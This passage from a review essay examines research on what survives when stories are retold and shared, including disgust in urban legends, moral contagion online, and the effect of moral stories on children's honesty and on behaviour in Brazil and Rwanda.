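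The advantage of morally good vignettes may also be a statistical artifact. In the same analysis, vignettes whose main emotion was disgust survived better than those that evoked gratitude or elevation, the uplifting feeling of seeing someone do good. Good deeds tend to produce gratitude and elevation, so the model estimated a positive effect for goodness and a negative effect for the feelings that come with it. The researchers were trying to separate the effects of about ten textual features with only 20 texts (ten vignettes in two versions), so one or two unusual vignettes could change the result considerably. The second experiment found the same pattern with different material, which makes the finding more credible, but it had only eight basic vignettes.

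Berl and colleagues may have found no benefit because the moral content in their stories differed from that in the vignettes. The moral statements in their creation stories were mostly prohibitions, and participants had no reason to care about the taboos of a society that doesn't exist. In the vignettes, the moral content was something a character did, and an act like the ferryman's is harder to separate from the plot than a rule is.

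### Moral choices that disappear

Some stories leave the audience to decide what would be right. In *The Disappearance of Moral Choice in Serially Reproduced Narratives*, Breithaupt, Gardner and colleagues (2013) describe pilot experiments in which people retelling such stories tended to remove that decision. In one story, Jessica is working the cash register at a university food court when she sees her friend Susan, who has little money, hide an apple in her bag. The story stops as Jessica starts to ring up the food, before she has done anything about the apple.

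The researchers examined 45 first retellings. When either Jessica or Susan narrated the story as "I," 23 of 30 retellings left the ending open. Only 40% of retellings of the third-person version did, and in more than half, Jessica let the theft pass. No reteller made her confront Susan, but not simply because everyone thought the theft was fine. Other readers, asked how important it was to punish or at least confront the wrongdoer, gave an average answer of 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 7.

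In the other story, Max is walking to a job interview when he sees two boys steal an old man's umbrella and throw it into a bush. Breithaupt and colleagues expected the retellings to polarize, with some making the boys worse and others making the prank harmless. They did, but in 10 of 26 cases Max's choice vanished within five retellings. The researchers conclude that "morality, within narratives, is a spectator sport." In one version, Max just keeps walking and wonders what kind of place he has come to.

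That is a large conclusion to draw from two pilot experiments, and the retellings of the food court story have a simpler explanation. A cashier who starts to ring up the food has arguably begun to let the matter go, so retellers may have thought they were reporting what happened. Discomfort with moral choices better explains the retellings of Max's story, which contains no such hint. If the effect is real, retelling could soon turn a story written to make people think through a dilemma into one that gives them the answer or leaves out the dilemma.

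### Feelings that outlast the facts

Much larger experiments suggest that retellers preserve some of a story's emotional effect even as they lose its details. Breithaupt summarizes two of them in *Narrative Retellings Preserve Happiness and Sadness*, with a total of 12,840 participants and 19,086 retellings. In the smaller one, people wrote happy or sad stories, and others retold them in 116 chains of three. For the larger one, the researchers wrote 97 versions of 15 basic stories. Each version was meant to convey happiness, sadness, embarrassment, disgust or risk, and its ending determined how strongly. One story is about a lonely student whose computer was stolen. In a mildly happy version the weather improves, and in a much happier one she falls in love.

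After three retellings, the stories had shrunk to about 28% of their original length. Other participants rated the retellings less coherent and more boring than the originals, but about as happy or sad. Average embarrassment also stayed about the same, although very embarrassing and mildly embarrassing stories became more alike. Disgust faded quickly, and risk also declined.

He and colleagues reanalyzed these retellings with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further to recognize the five emotional categories and their strength. They compared the model's internal representations of the originals with those of the retellings. All five categories survived to some extent, with disgust and risk again the weakest. But there were only three basic stories for each emotion, so the model could have learned to recognize topics. A retelling may look emotionally similar to the original partly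 because it is still about a messy roommate. (*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* compares human retellings with a chatbot's.)

A difference in measurement can explain why disgust faded in Breithaupt's study while disgusting vignettes survived especially well in Stubbersfield's. Stubbersfield's team counted propositions, whereas Breithaupt's raters judged how disgusting the whole text was. A reteller can keep the urine in the smoothie and describe it so flatly that nobody feels sick. Breithaupt's finding on risk is harder to reconcile with the experiments in which chains amplified danger. In the work on medical warnings that *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* cites, the researchers had prompted participants to pay attention to risk, and the warnings could have mattered to them personally. Breithaupt's risk stories were about characters who crossed an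 icy bridge or borrowed money to buy shares. People may amplify dangers they could face themselves but lose interest in those that threaten only fictional characters.

Breithaupt suggests that happiness and sadness last because they act as verdicts on what happened. A happy ending rewards good behavior or luck, and a sad one marks failure, bad luck or punishment. On this view, retellers remember the verdict and choose or invent events that lead to it. A value-laden story could then keep its judgment of a character long after people had forgotten the reasons. The idea is attractive, but the experiments didn't test it directly because they didn't vary whether characters deserved their endings. The lonely student, for example, does nothing to earn her romance. Stubbersfield's vignettes with consequences come closer to a test, and the consequences didn't help them survive.

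*Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports a similar experiment on surprise. The researchers wrote three stories of 13 to 16 sentences, each with seven alternative endings ranging from predictable to very surprising. In one ending, a character solves a problem by swimming in a pond fully clothed. A total of 635 people retold the stories in 285 chains of three, and 500 others rated how surprising the retellings were. The final versions kept only 23.5% of the details, but their surprise ratings correlated strongly with those of the originals (0.69, 0.86 and 0.93 for the three stories).

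The key event had disappeared completely from 30.7% of the final retellings. The surprise ratings of these retellings still correlated with those of the originals, at 0.46, 0.15 and 0.43 for the three stories, even though the versions of each story differed only in that event. Retellers may have replaced a forgotten surprise with a new one, or kept some of the original's tone. The effect was much weaker without the event, however. Average ratings for the seven versions of a story differed by between about half a point and two points on a seven-point scale, compared with three to five points when the event was fully present. Two statistical methods also gave different results about which stories showed the effect. The story with the highest correlation showed no clear difference between its most and least surprising versions, while the story with the lowest correlation did. Some surprise probably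 survives without the event that caused it, but most of it depends on people remembering that event.

### Few chains, few stories

The number of participants can make these experiments look larger than they are. If the first person in a chain forgets that somebody slashed Nigel's tire, the next three can't pass it on. Forty people in ten chains therefore provide much less independent evidence than forty people who each read the original. The experiments by Stubbersfield's team had ten and twelve chains, compared with 92 in Bebbington's and 285 in the experiment on surprise.

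These experiments used few stories, which limits how far their results generalize, even with many chains. Bebbington and colleagues used one story, Berl and colleagues two, and the main experiment on surprise three. With the 92 chains in Bebbington and colleagues' experiment, we can be fairly confident that people keep the negative events of that story better than the positive ones. We can be less confident about negative events in general, because the ones in that story may also have been more vivid or more important to the plot.

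The participants were also a narrow group. Those in Stubbersfield's experiments were about 22 on average, and more than three quarters were women. Berl and colleagues recruited online in Britain and the United States, and the surprise experiment used American adults. This matters because Griffiths and Kalish's result implies that what survives retelling depends on what retellers expect. Bartlett's English readers left out ghosts that an audience familiar with such tales would probably have kept. Retellers who expect virtue to be rewarded might likewise preserve different stories from those who expect it to go unrewarded.

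The procedure is also artificial. Participants usually retell a text minutes after reading it, to someone who can't interrupt or look bored. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) examines another difference, between typing out a story from memory and passing it on with a click. Most chains also stop after three or four people.

Because each person in a chain hears one version from one predecessor, the method probably makes stories look more fragile than they are. Outside the experiment, a child may hear a folktale from a parent, a teacher and several friends. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment that compared learning twice from the same person with learning once from each of two people. Transmission was better with two people, presumably because one can supply what the other has forgotten.

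## Folktales, legends and online sharing: what spreads outside the laboratory

In most transmission chains, a researcher picks the story and every participant has to retell it. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore a story, and they never repeat most of what they hear. To study what spreads there, researchers compare famous stories with obscure ones, count what people share online, or ask people what they would pass on.

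### Famous and forgotten Grimm tales

"Cinderella" is far better known than "The Donkey Lettuce," although the Brothers Grimm published both. In *Memory and Mystery*, Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues (2006) tested whether counterintuitive content could explain such differences. They searched Google for the title of each of the 200 tales in the Grimms' 1857 edition, together with the word "Grimm," in German and in English. The number of web pages ranged from 12 for "The Ditmarsh Tale of Lies" to 34,430 for "Cinderella." They chose 21 of the tales with the most web pages and 21 obscure tales of about the same length. The famous tales averaged 8,404 web pages and the obscure ones 148.

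Two raters who did not know the hypothesis counted the counterintuitive elements in each tale. A talking mirror counted once, however often it spoke. "Little Red Riding Hood" has two such elements: the wolf talks, and the girl and her grandmother come out of its belly alive.

| Counterintuitive elements | Famous tales | Obscure tales | Share that were famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
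| 2 to 3 | 13 | 4 | 76% |
| More than 3 | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Merely bizarre elements, such as a gingerbread house, were about equally common in both groups.

Norenzayan and colleagues chose the range of two to three counterintuitive elements after seeing where the famous tales clustered. The average number of these elements did not differ meaningfully between the groups. With only 42 tales and a free choice of range, a researcher has a fair chance of finding a range that separates the groups by luck. Applying the same range to a different collection of tales would be a much better test.

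Norenzayan and colleagues think that tales with a few strange elements succeed because people remember them better. Students did expect to remember the famous tales better, but familiarity could explain this, since on average 41% of them already knew a given famous tale, compared with 5% for an obscure one. In the team's experiment with lists, those with a few counterintuitive items did best, but people recalled the ordinary items in them, such as "closing door," better than the counterintuitive ones, such as "thirsty door" (28% against 22% after a week). The counterintuitive items may still have helped people remember the list as a whole.

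A tale's history can also make it famous. In the numbering that Norenzayan and colleagues give from the Grimms' collection, 11 of the 21 famous tales are among the first 30, compared with one of the obscure tales. Parents reading from the front, or editors choosing tales for schoolbooks, would have found those first. The Grimms may have put the most appealing tales near the front, so the order may partly reflect quality. They also added tales over successive editions, so some had been in print for decades longer than others. Later, Disney filmed "Snow White," "Cinderella" and "Sleeping Beauty." Each new version makes the next publisher or teacher more likely to choose the same tale, and a printed tale can survive even if nobody remembers it.

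Comparing tales from a single edition rules out some differences, such as the fame of the collectors. But a count of web pages reflects both a tale's appeal and its promotion by publishers, schools and studios. If a tale with three strange elements had an early advantage for some unrelated reason, two centuries of promotion could have greatly increased that advantage.

The students also rated whether each tale contained a moral lesson. The famous tales scored 4.76 on a seven-point scale and the obscure ones 4.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students were more willing to tell the famous tales to a seven-year-old, but there was no clear difference in how willing they were to tell the two sets to friends. Adults who choose stories for children may therefore have strongly influenced which tales survived.

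### Disgust in urban legends

Urban legends have no fixed text, and people usually tell them as true. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) examined whether disgust helps them spread. In the first study, 63 students rated 112 legends, most of which contained something revolting. The students were more willing to pass on legends they found interesting, surprising or plausible. Disgust also helped, but only in analyses that controlled for other features, such as plausibility. Neither a moral lesson nor practical information made a clear difference.

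In a second experiment, Heath and colleagues changed the legends, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They wrote three versions of each of 12 legends and gave 42 students one version of each. In one legend, a man buys a soda with a dead rat in it. He notices the smell before drinking in the mildest version, drinks some of the soda in the middle one, and swallows pieces of the rat in the most disgusting one. Students rated how willing they were to pass each story on using a seven-point scale, and the most disgusting versions scored 0.71 points higher than the mildest. The middle versions scored hardly any higher. For 10 of the 12 legends, students were more willing to pass on the most disgusting version than the mildest, even though they found the most disgusting versions less plausible.

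Plausibility helped legends spread, but people can judge a legend plausible without checking any facts. Heath and colleagues recount that the sociologist Joel Best looked into reports of dangerous Halloween treats going back to 1958 and found a few minor cuts, with most of the reports being hoaxes. Yet in a 1985 poll, 60% of parents worried that their children might become victims.

Heath and colleagues also checked ten websites devoted to urban legends. They scored 76 legends for seven kinds of disgusting content, such as contact with bodily fluids. A legend about a woman who bites into fried chicken and finds it is a rat scores at least two, for the animal and for eating it. Each additional kind of disgusting content raised the chance that another site listed the legend by about 20%. These counts reflect real decisions by people who enjoy collecting and debunking legends, but those people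 may like disgusting stories more than the public does. Every legend in the sample contained at least one disgusting element, so the counts can't show whether disgusting legends spread better than legends without any.

### Anger and awe in the news

A newspaper's website can show both which articles readers share and which they could have shared. For *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2011) used a program that checked the *New York Times* home page every 15 minutes for three months in 2008. The program collected 6,956 articles, 20% of which made the site's most e-mailed list. Software counted the positive and negative words in every article, and human raters scored about 2,600 of the articles for how much anger, anxiety, sadness and awe they evoked.

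Berger and Milkman report that a rise of one standard deviation in anger increased an article's chance of reaching the *New York Times* most-emailed list by 34%. The same rise in awe increased it by 30% and in anxiety by 21%, while in sadness it reduced the chance by 16%. An article with a 20% chance would therefore have a chance of about 27% if it were one standard deviation angrier, and about 17% if it were one standard deviation sadder. Positive and negative words both helped, but positive words helped more. Disgust had no clear effect, perhaps because the newspaper publishes few disgusting stories.

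Berger and Milkman argue that anger and awe lead people to share articles because these emotions are physiologically arousing, and arousal stirs people to act. In one of their small experiments testing this, 45 people read one of two versions of a story about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. In the first, the airline refused to pay and the baggage handlers seemed not to care, and readers rated their willingness to share the story at 5.71 out of 7 on average. In the second, the airline offered to help with the cost, and the average was 3.37. Readers of the first version also reported feeling more energized.

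In that experiment, the airline also behaves worse in the angrier version, so people may have shared the story to warn their friends or shame the company. Another experiment supports the arousal explanation. It used a joke about a pork sausage company that hires a rabbi as its spokesman, and the arousal again made people more willing to share. But Stubbersfield's team found that arousing vignettes had no advantage in retelling. If both results are right, arousal makes people want to pass a story on but doesn't help them reproduce it.

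Promotion also mattered. An extra 2.9 hours as the lead story on the home page had about the same effect as the rise in anger. Berger and Milkman could control for promotion because they knew where each article had appeared and for how long, but no such record exists for a folktale like "Cinderella."

### The dispute over moral words

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, using one list of moral words and another of emotional words. Some words, such as "hate," are on both lists. Each of these moral-emotional words in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, after adjusting for factors such as the author's number of followers. If the increase compounds with each word, a tweet with three of them would get about 73% more retweets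 than one with none.

Moral words without emotional content made little difference to sharing, with effects between −2% and +4%. This fits the weak results for moral lessons in folktales and legends. Whether positive or negative moral-emotional words did better depended on the topic. Positive ones helped tweets about same-sex marriage spread, and negative ones helped tweets about climate change. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words increased sharing more among people with the tweeter's politics than among opponents.

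Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data but questioned their interpretation. They applied the method to six other sets of tweets, on subjects from COVID-19 to Brexit, and found the expected effect in only two. One of those effects disappeared when they added the original study's controls. Among tweets about the #MeToo movement, each moral-emotional word was associated with about 9% less sharing.

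They then counted the letters X, Y and Z in every tweet. There is no known reason why these letters would make people share a tweet, but the counts predicted more sharing in four of the six sets. In five sets, they also predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words alone did. Burton and colleagues argue that large collections of tweets contain many accidental correlations, and that an ordinary statistical test can't tell which ones reflect a cause. They do not conclude that moral language has no effect. They could not run the letter test on the original tweets, so we don't know whether the same problem affected the 2017 result.

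Moral language is also hard to measure. A program that counts words may count "kind" as a moral word even in the phrase "a kind of dog". In Burton and colleagues' checks, a classifier based on the word lists matched human judgments of moral language fairly well in #MeToo tweets, but did only about as well as chance in a collection that included hate speech.

In 2025, Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied with a preregistered replication on 849,266 tweets, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 15% more sharing. They also pooled earlier studies, 27 from five laboratories according to their preprint. An entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, quotes an average effect of 13% (95% confidence interval 6% to 20%).

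The reply makes it unlikely that the original correlation was a fluke, though the effect is probably smaller than 20%. It doesn't settle whether the words cause the sharing, because an outrageous event may lead people both to write angrily and to share what they read about it. Registering an analysis in advance stops researchers from picking the most flattering result, but it can't remove this confounding.

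More recent studies suggest that the effect depends on the subject and the audience. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals for a problem. The effect weakened or reversed when the topic was a structural failure of government. PsyPost describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to read different wordings of a message supporting abortion rights. Liberals were less willing to share the message when it appealed to the sanctity of the family and social order than when it appealed to individual rights. The wording made no such difference to conservatives. Random assignment makes this better evidence of a cause than observational studies of tweets, however large, although the experiment tested only one message.

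Wide sharing may weaken a story's moral force. In an abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Normalizing* (2025), Daniel Effron and William Brady propose that hearing repeatedly about the same wrongdoing dulls people's emotional response, which can make them condemn it less. They also describe a competing process in which people's reasoning about the repeated reports affects their judgment.

### Retelling a story or clicking on it

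Unlike retelling a story, forwarding it online doesn't require remembering it. Forwarding also makes an exact copy, so nobody along the way can forget the ending or replace an unfamiliar detail. We should therefore expect features that help memory to matter less online, and the sharer's motives to matter more.

Acerbi tested this by using the same stories in a retelling experiment and a sharing experiment. He wrote three stories of five or six sentences, each in two versions that differed in one detail. The detail made one version more negative in one story, more threatening in another and more disgusting in the third. In the disgusting story, a disease breaks out in a hospital, and the likely source is either feces in the toilets or people touching one another. In the first experiment, 1,080 people in Britain retold the stories in 360 chains of three, and coders counted how many of the original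 facts survived. In the second, 1,200 people read one version of each story and said whether they would share it. Half imagined posting it anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing it with friends on social media.

| Added detail | Retelling | Sharing anonymously | Sharing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Helped | Helped | Helped |
| Threatening | Helped | No clear effect | No clear effect |
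| Disgusting | No clear effect | Hurt | No clear effect |

The negative detail raised the odds of sharing by about 90% in the anonymous condition and 83% among friends. The threatening detail also seemed to raise them, by 26% and 18%, but these estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Threats may still help stories spread online. People agreed to share only 27% of the stories anonymously and 18% with friends.

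The failure of disgust is surprising given Heath's experiments and Eriksson and Coultas's finding, as reported by Acerbi, that disgusting content did better in all three phases of transmission. Both versions of the hospital story are about infection, so the neutral version may already have been unpleasant enough. When Acerbi looked only at the detail that differed between versions, however, the disgusting detail survived retelling better than its neutral counterpart, while the threatening detail did not. People may remember a disgusting detail without remembering more of the rest of the story, such as the hospital's name.

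Acerbi suggests that content biases may be stronger in retelling than in online sharing, because retelling involves memory. The added detail helped retelling in four of six comparisons and sharing in two of twelve, counting the original experiments and their repetitions separately. This result is tentative, because there was only one story for each kind of content, and the two negative versions differed more in their ratings than the other pairs did. The participants also only said what they would share. Acerbi notes that such answers predict real sharing fairly well, though small differences might change the outcome.

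Earlier experiments on urban legends support this. Live Science's *Why Some Urban Legends Go Viral* reports that people were about equally willing to pass on legends about social relationships and legends about threats to survival, but remembered the social ones longer. A preference for gossip may therefore give a story a large advantage where people retell stories from memory, but a much smaller one online, where they can share a story without remembering it.

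People sometimes prefer to pass on positive stories rather than negative ones. *Individual Choose-to-Transmit Decisions* (Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018) reports six online studies in the United States. In two of them, participants chose positive, calm vignettes more often than negative, arousing ones about threats and social interactions. In two others, people were more willing to tell emotional stories to friends than to strangers or people they disliked. In another, participants preferred to pass on stories they had altered themselves. The researchers concluded that no major theory of transmission easily explains all of these results.

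These choices may be compatible with Acerbi's finding, because Acerbi compared negative stories with neutral ones, while Van Leeuwen and colleagues compared them with positive ones. People may like sharing good news most, bad news somewhat less and neutral news least. Berger and Milkman found the same order for positive and negative words. The two sets of results are harder to reconcile on arousal. Van Leeuwen's positive vignettes were also the calm ones, so people may have chosen them because they were positive, even though they were calm.

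Stubbersfield's team used reputation to explain why good deeds have an advantage in retelling, and it could explain some of these preferences too. Acerbi cites evidence that the news people read most differs from the news they share most.

A slight preference can matter online because sharing compounds. Suppose everyone who shares a story reaches ten new people, each of whom shares it with probability 0.08. Each sharer then produces 0.8 new sharers on average, and the expected total, including the first sharer, is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5 people. If a small change to the story raises the probability by a fifth, to 0.096, the expected total is 1 / (1 − 0.96), or 25. Real audiences overlap and run out, and a platform's ranking system may promote or bury a popular post. Still, an experiment that asks each person about a story once, as Acerbi's did, could miss an advantage that becomes large on a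 real network.

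## When stories change what people do

A person can remember a story about honesty, agree with it, and still lie the next time the truth would be embarrassing. To test whether a story changes behavior, researchers therefore have to give its audience a chance to act. This is easiest with small children, because temptations for them are simple to set up.

### Confessing to a peek

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested 268 Canadian children aged 3 to 7, one at a time. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed which toys were on it from the sounds they made. The first two were easy, such as a duck that quacked. The sound for the third was music from a greeting card, which gave no clue to what the toy was. The experimenter then said she had left a storybook in her car, told the child not to turn around, and left the room for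 a minute. A hidden camera recorded 198 of the children, or 74%, turning to look.

When the experimenter came back, she didn't know whether the child had peeked. She covered the toy and read the child one of four picture books. "The Tortoise and the Hare" has nothing to do with lying and served as the control. In "Pinocchio," the puppet's nose grows each time he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf," the shepherd boy lies so often that nobody believes him when a wolf does come, and it eats him and his sheep. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree," George admits cutting down the tree to his father, who praises him for telling the truth. The experimenter then asked whether it is OK to tell lies, got the child to agree to tell the truth, and asked whether the child had peeked.

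Only the George Washington story clearly helped, although Lee and colleagues had expected all three moral stories to. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 50% of the peekers confessed after hearing it, compared with around 30% after the control story. Confessions after "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" did not differ significantly from those after the control story. The children's age made no clear difference to these results, although older children were less likely to peek.

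In a second experiment, 60 more children heard the George Washington story with a new ending, in which George denies cutting down the tree. His father finds out, takes away his ax as punishment, and says he is very disappointed. Only about 30% of the children who had peeked confessed after hearing this version, according to Now I Know's *The Case of George Washington versus Pinocchio*, so the story no longer had an advantage. Lee and colleagues conclude that praising honesty may work better than warning against lies.

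But the new ending changed two things. George is no longer praised, and he no longer confesses, so the children lost both an example of confessing and a reason to follow it. A version in which George confesses and his father merely nods would separate the two effects. The experimenter's instructions also varied. After the original story she asked children to be like George Washington, and after the stories about liars she asked them not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy. Lee and colleagues say the procedure was otherwise the same for the altered story as for the original. If they mean this literally, the experimenter asked children to tell the truth and to be like a boy who had just lied.

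The order of events also favored the story about confessing. The children heard it after they had peeked, so they could only choose whether to admit to peeking. A frightening story might do more to stop a child from misbehaving than to get a confession afterwards, and this experiment couldn't detect that.

### Later tests of the same idea

Sai and colleagues repeated the test with 108 Chinese children aged 5 and 6, using stories about Chinese figures. In the positive story, Guo Moruo admits to picking his uncle's flowers, and his uncle praises his honesty. In the negative one, Sima Guang falsely claims to have found a way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. The control story is about a man who gets up early to practice with his sword. All the children peeked. Of the 36 in each group, 3 confessed after the control story, 5 after the negative story and 13 after the positive one.

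This experiment compared the positive and negative stories, and the positive one did better. But the positive story is also closer to the child's situation, since Guo Moruo has broken a rule and owns up, whereas Sima Guang, in the negative story, is boasting. In a second study, the experimenter told children only that she would be happy if they told the truth, and 5 of 35 peekers confessed. When she read the positive story before making the same appeal, 13 of 35 did. The story apparently had an effect that the appeal alone didn't, and adding the appeal to the story made no difference.

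Sai and colleagues, however, cite a Romanian study in which neither positive nor negative stories increased confessions among children aged 3 to 6. The hero was an imaginary prince, and they suggest that only stories about actual humans may promote honesty. *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 383 children aged 3 to 6 in which positive stories worked only when the experimenter encouraged the children to be like the protagonist. Lee and colleagues had warned that this encouragement might be necessary, because every child in their study who heard the George Washington story also received it. The Chinese children confessed more without it, so it can't always be necessary, but that result depends on ten extra confessions.

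Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, tested older Chinese children, aged 7 to 11. They classed 79.2% as honest after the George Washington story and 42.6% after the control story. These figures include children who never peeked, but the children decided whether to peek before they heard a story. If one group happened to contain more obedient children, its story would look more effective than it was. After the version in which George lies and loses his ax, 60% counted as honest. Liang and colleagues treat this as no effect because the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076), but a difference of 17 percentage points is not small. The negative story also did slightly better than the control story in Sai's experiment.

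I would not conclude, then, that cautionary tales do nothing.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that a story in which someone is praised for owning up can get more young children to own up a few minutes later. The effect is modest. Half of the children who peeked in Lee's study and nearly two thirds of those in Sai's still lied after the positive story, and neither team checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

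### Characters like the audience

Pinocchio is a puppet and George Washington is a boy, so children may also have found George easier to imitate. In an experiment with 96 children aged 4 to 6, Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea tested whether it matters that a character is human (Education Week, 2017). In the procedure described in the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, each child received 10 stickers and could give some to another child. The researchers then read the child one of three books: a story about sharing that had human characters, the same story with talking animals in clothes, or a book about seeds. Afterwards the child received new stickers and could share again.

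Children gave away more stickers than before if they had heard the human story, and fewer if they had heard the animal story or the book about seeds. Sharing also fell after the seeds book, so the animal story probably had no effect rather than making children selfish. Among children who heard the animal story, those who attributed more human characteristics to animals like those in the story shared more. This fits the idea that a lesson carries over when hearers see the character as similar to themselves. But the researchers could not assign children to see animals as human, and children who do so may differ in other ways that affect their generosity.

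Comprehension is another possible explanation, because children who miss the point of a story about sharing can't act on it, even if the characters are like them. In *Storybook Characters' Influence on Story Comprehension*, a study of 108 preschoolers, children understood a story better when its characters were human than when they were animals with names like "fox," though they preferred the animals.

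Russell and Cain (2022), in *The Animals in Moral Tales*, failed to reproduce the advantage of human characters. They read 179 children aged 3 to 7 one of four books, whose characters were either humans or animals and were either sharing things or just busy. Every group gave away more stickers after the story than before, and the human story about sharing did no better than the others. The study was larger than the original, and its design was stronger in one respect, because the "busy" books separated the effect of the lesson from that of the type of character. Its result makes the original finding much less certain.

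A team at the National University of Singapore (NUS) tested whether using animal characters changes a story's effect on children's honesty. More than 200 children took part, according to NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025). They heard the George Washington story with George as a human, an elephant or a rat, or a control version in which a human George does not confess. NUS's *Can classic moral stories with anthropomorphized animal characters promote children’s honesty?* (2025) reports that the human George made 3- and 4-year-olds more honest than the control version did. The rat, an animal the children disliked, was significantly less effective than the human. None of the versions made a difference to 5- and 6-year-olds. Sai and colleagues attribute this to the control story, which was also about wrongdoing, because so many children in that age group confessed after hearing it that there was little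 room for improvement.

A superficial resemblance between child and character doesn't seem to be enough to change behavior. In Kruse, Faller and Read's *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?* (2020), children whose books were personalized with their own names shared no more than others. Children retold the stories about sharing in more detail than the control story, so they had evidently taken in the plot, but more detailed retellings did not come with more generosity.

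### Brazilian soap operas and family size

Television serials run for months and reach millions of people, while picture-book experiments last about ten minutes, but researchers seldom get to decide who sees the serials. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) relied instead on the gradual spread of Rede Globo, the network with a near monopoly on Brazilian soap operas, or *novelas*. In the 115 *novelas* they examined from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or younger had no children and another 21% had only one. Real Brazilian women had far more, with a fertility rate of 5.8 children per woman in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991.

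La Ferrara and colleagues compared changes over time within 3,475 areas, because Globo may have reached richer areas first, which would make a simple comparison of places with and without it misleading. For example, if annual births per 1,000 women fell from 110 to 100 in a town that got the signal, and from 110 to 106 over the same years in a town that didn't, the estimated effect of the signal would be 6 fewer births per 1,000 women. This estimate is fair only if the two towns would have followed the same trend without the signal.

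The actual estimate was about the same size as the one in this example. Globo coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average, about as much as two additional years of schooling. It had no clear effect on women under 25, but the reduction was 8% for women aged 25 to 34 and 11% for those aged 35 to 44, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner rather than started later. The effect was also stronger in poorer and less educated households.

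Several checks support the view that Globo lowered fertility. Fertility did not begin to fall in an area until Globo arrived, and neither Globo's future arrival nor its presence in neighboring areas predicted local births. Governments also gave out broadcasting licenses largely as political favors, which makes it less likely that Globo was expanding into areas where families already wanted fewer children.

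It is harder to show that the *novelas*, rather than television in general, were responsible. People who watch in the evening may have less time for other things, and advertisements also show small, prosperous families. La Ferrara and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their children after that year's main characters. A rival network, SBT, broadcast imported Mexican and American programs, and its arrival had no significant effect on fertility. Globo's effect was also stronger after *novelas* about upward social mobility, and among women close in age to that year's heroines. The finding about age is the most informative, because a general effect of television shouldn't depend on how old the heroine is. It also supports a role for resemblance in a setting quite unlike the sticker experiments. The version published in 2012 keeps these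 main conclusions.

The *novelas* repeatedly showed attractive lives with few children, and did not have to preach about family size to have this effect. But Brazilian fertility halved in about two decades, and an effect of 6% accounts for only a small part of that decline.

### A radio drama in Rwanda

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck randomly assigned a radio serial, *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"). The organization LaBenevolencija produced it ten years after the Rwandan genocide. The serial follows two fictional communities whose conflict resembles the one between Hutus and Tutsis. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, defying leaders who want war. Other characters explain the psychology of violence and trauma directly.

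Paluck sorted 12 communities into similar pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard a serial about reproductive health and AIDS. In each community, 40 adults met once a month for a year to listen to four episodes together, because Rwandans often listen to the radio in groups.

At the end of the year, the lessons the characters had explained had barely changed what listeners believed. Both groups were equally likely to agree that mass violence grows out of small acts and that bystanders share responsibility. On two points, the *Musekeweya* listeners were further from the program's message than the other group. They were less convinced that people can recover from trauma, and in discussions they more often blamed violence on "evil people" (17.4% of the time against 4.9%), an idea the program set out to refute. Many listeners had lived through the genocide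 that the program was explaining, and one said it "fell upon us like a sudden rain."

Listeners' views on how people should behave had changed more. Someone with a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group would have had roughly a 40% chance after a year of listening to *Musekeweya*. Listeners were also more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree, that they should talk about painful experiences, and that trusting others is not naive.

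To measure behavior, Paluck gave each community a portable stereo and the year's episodes on cassette at a farewell party. Two researchers discreetly wrote down how the group decided who would look after the stereo and pay for batteries. In the health groups, somebody usually proposed giving the stereo to the local authority, and everyone agreed. The *Musekeweya* groups were more likely to argue. Across the six communities in each condition, they raised seven dissenting opinions and made seven remarks about the group's ability to cooperate, compared with one of each in the health groups.

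Paluck concludes that campaigns against prejudice may work better if they target social norms (what people think others do and approve of) rather than personal beliefs. The conclusion is plausible, but the questionnaire did not clearly separate the two. Paluck counted "It is naive to trust" as a statement about norms, though it could easily be read as a personal belief. The behavioral evidence consists of a few remarks from twelve meetings. It is still valuable because people were arguing over something they wanted and thought the study was finished, so they had little reason to perform for the researchers.

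Because everyone listened in groups, we also can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of hearing it with neighbors. A person who hears others cheer for the young couple learns about the village as well as the characters. This is close to Gervais and Henrich's view that commitment to an idea depends on seeing who else accepts it.

### A television series about HIV in Nigeria

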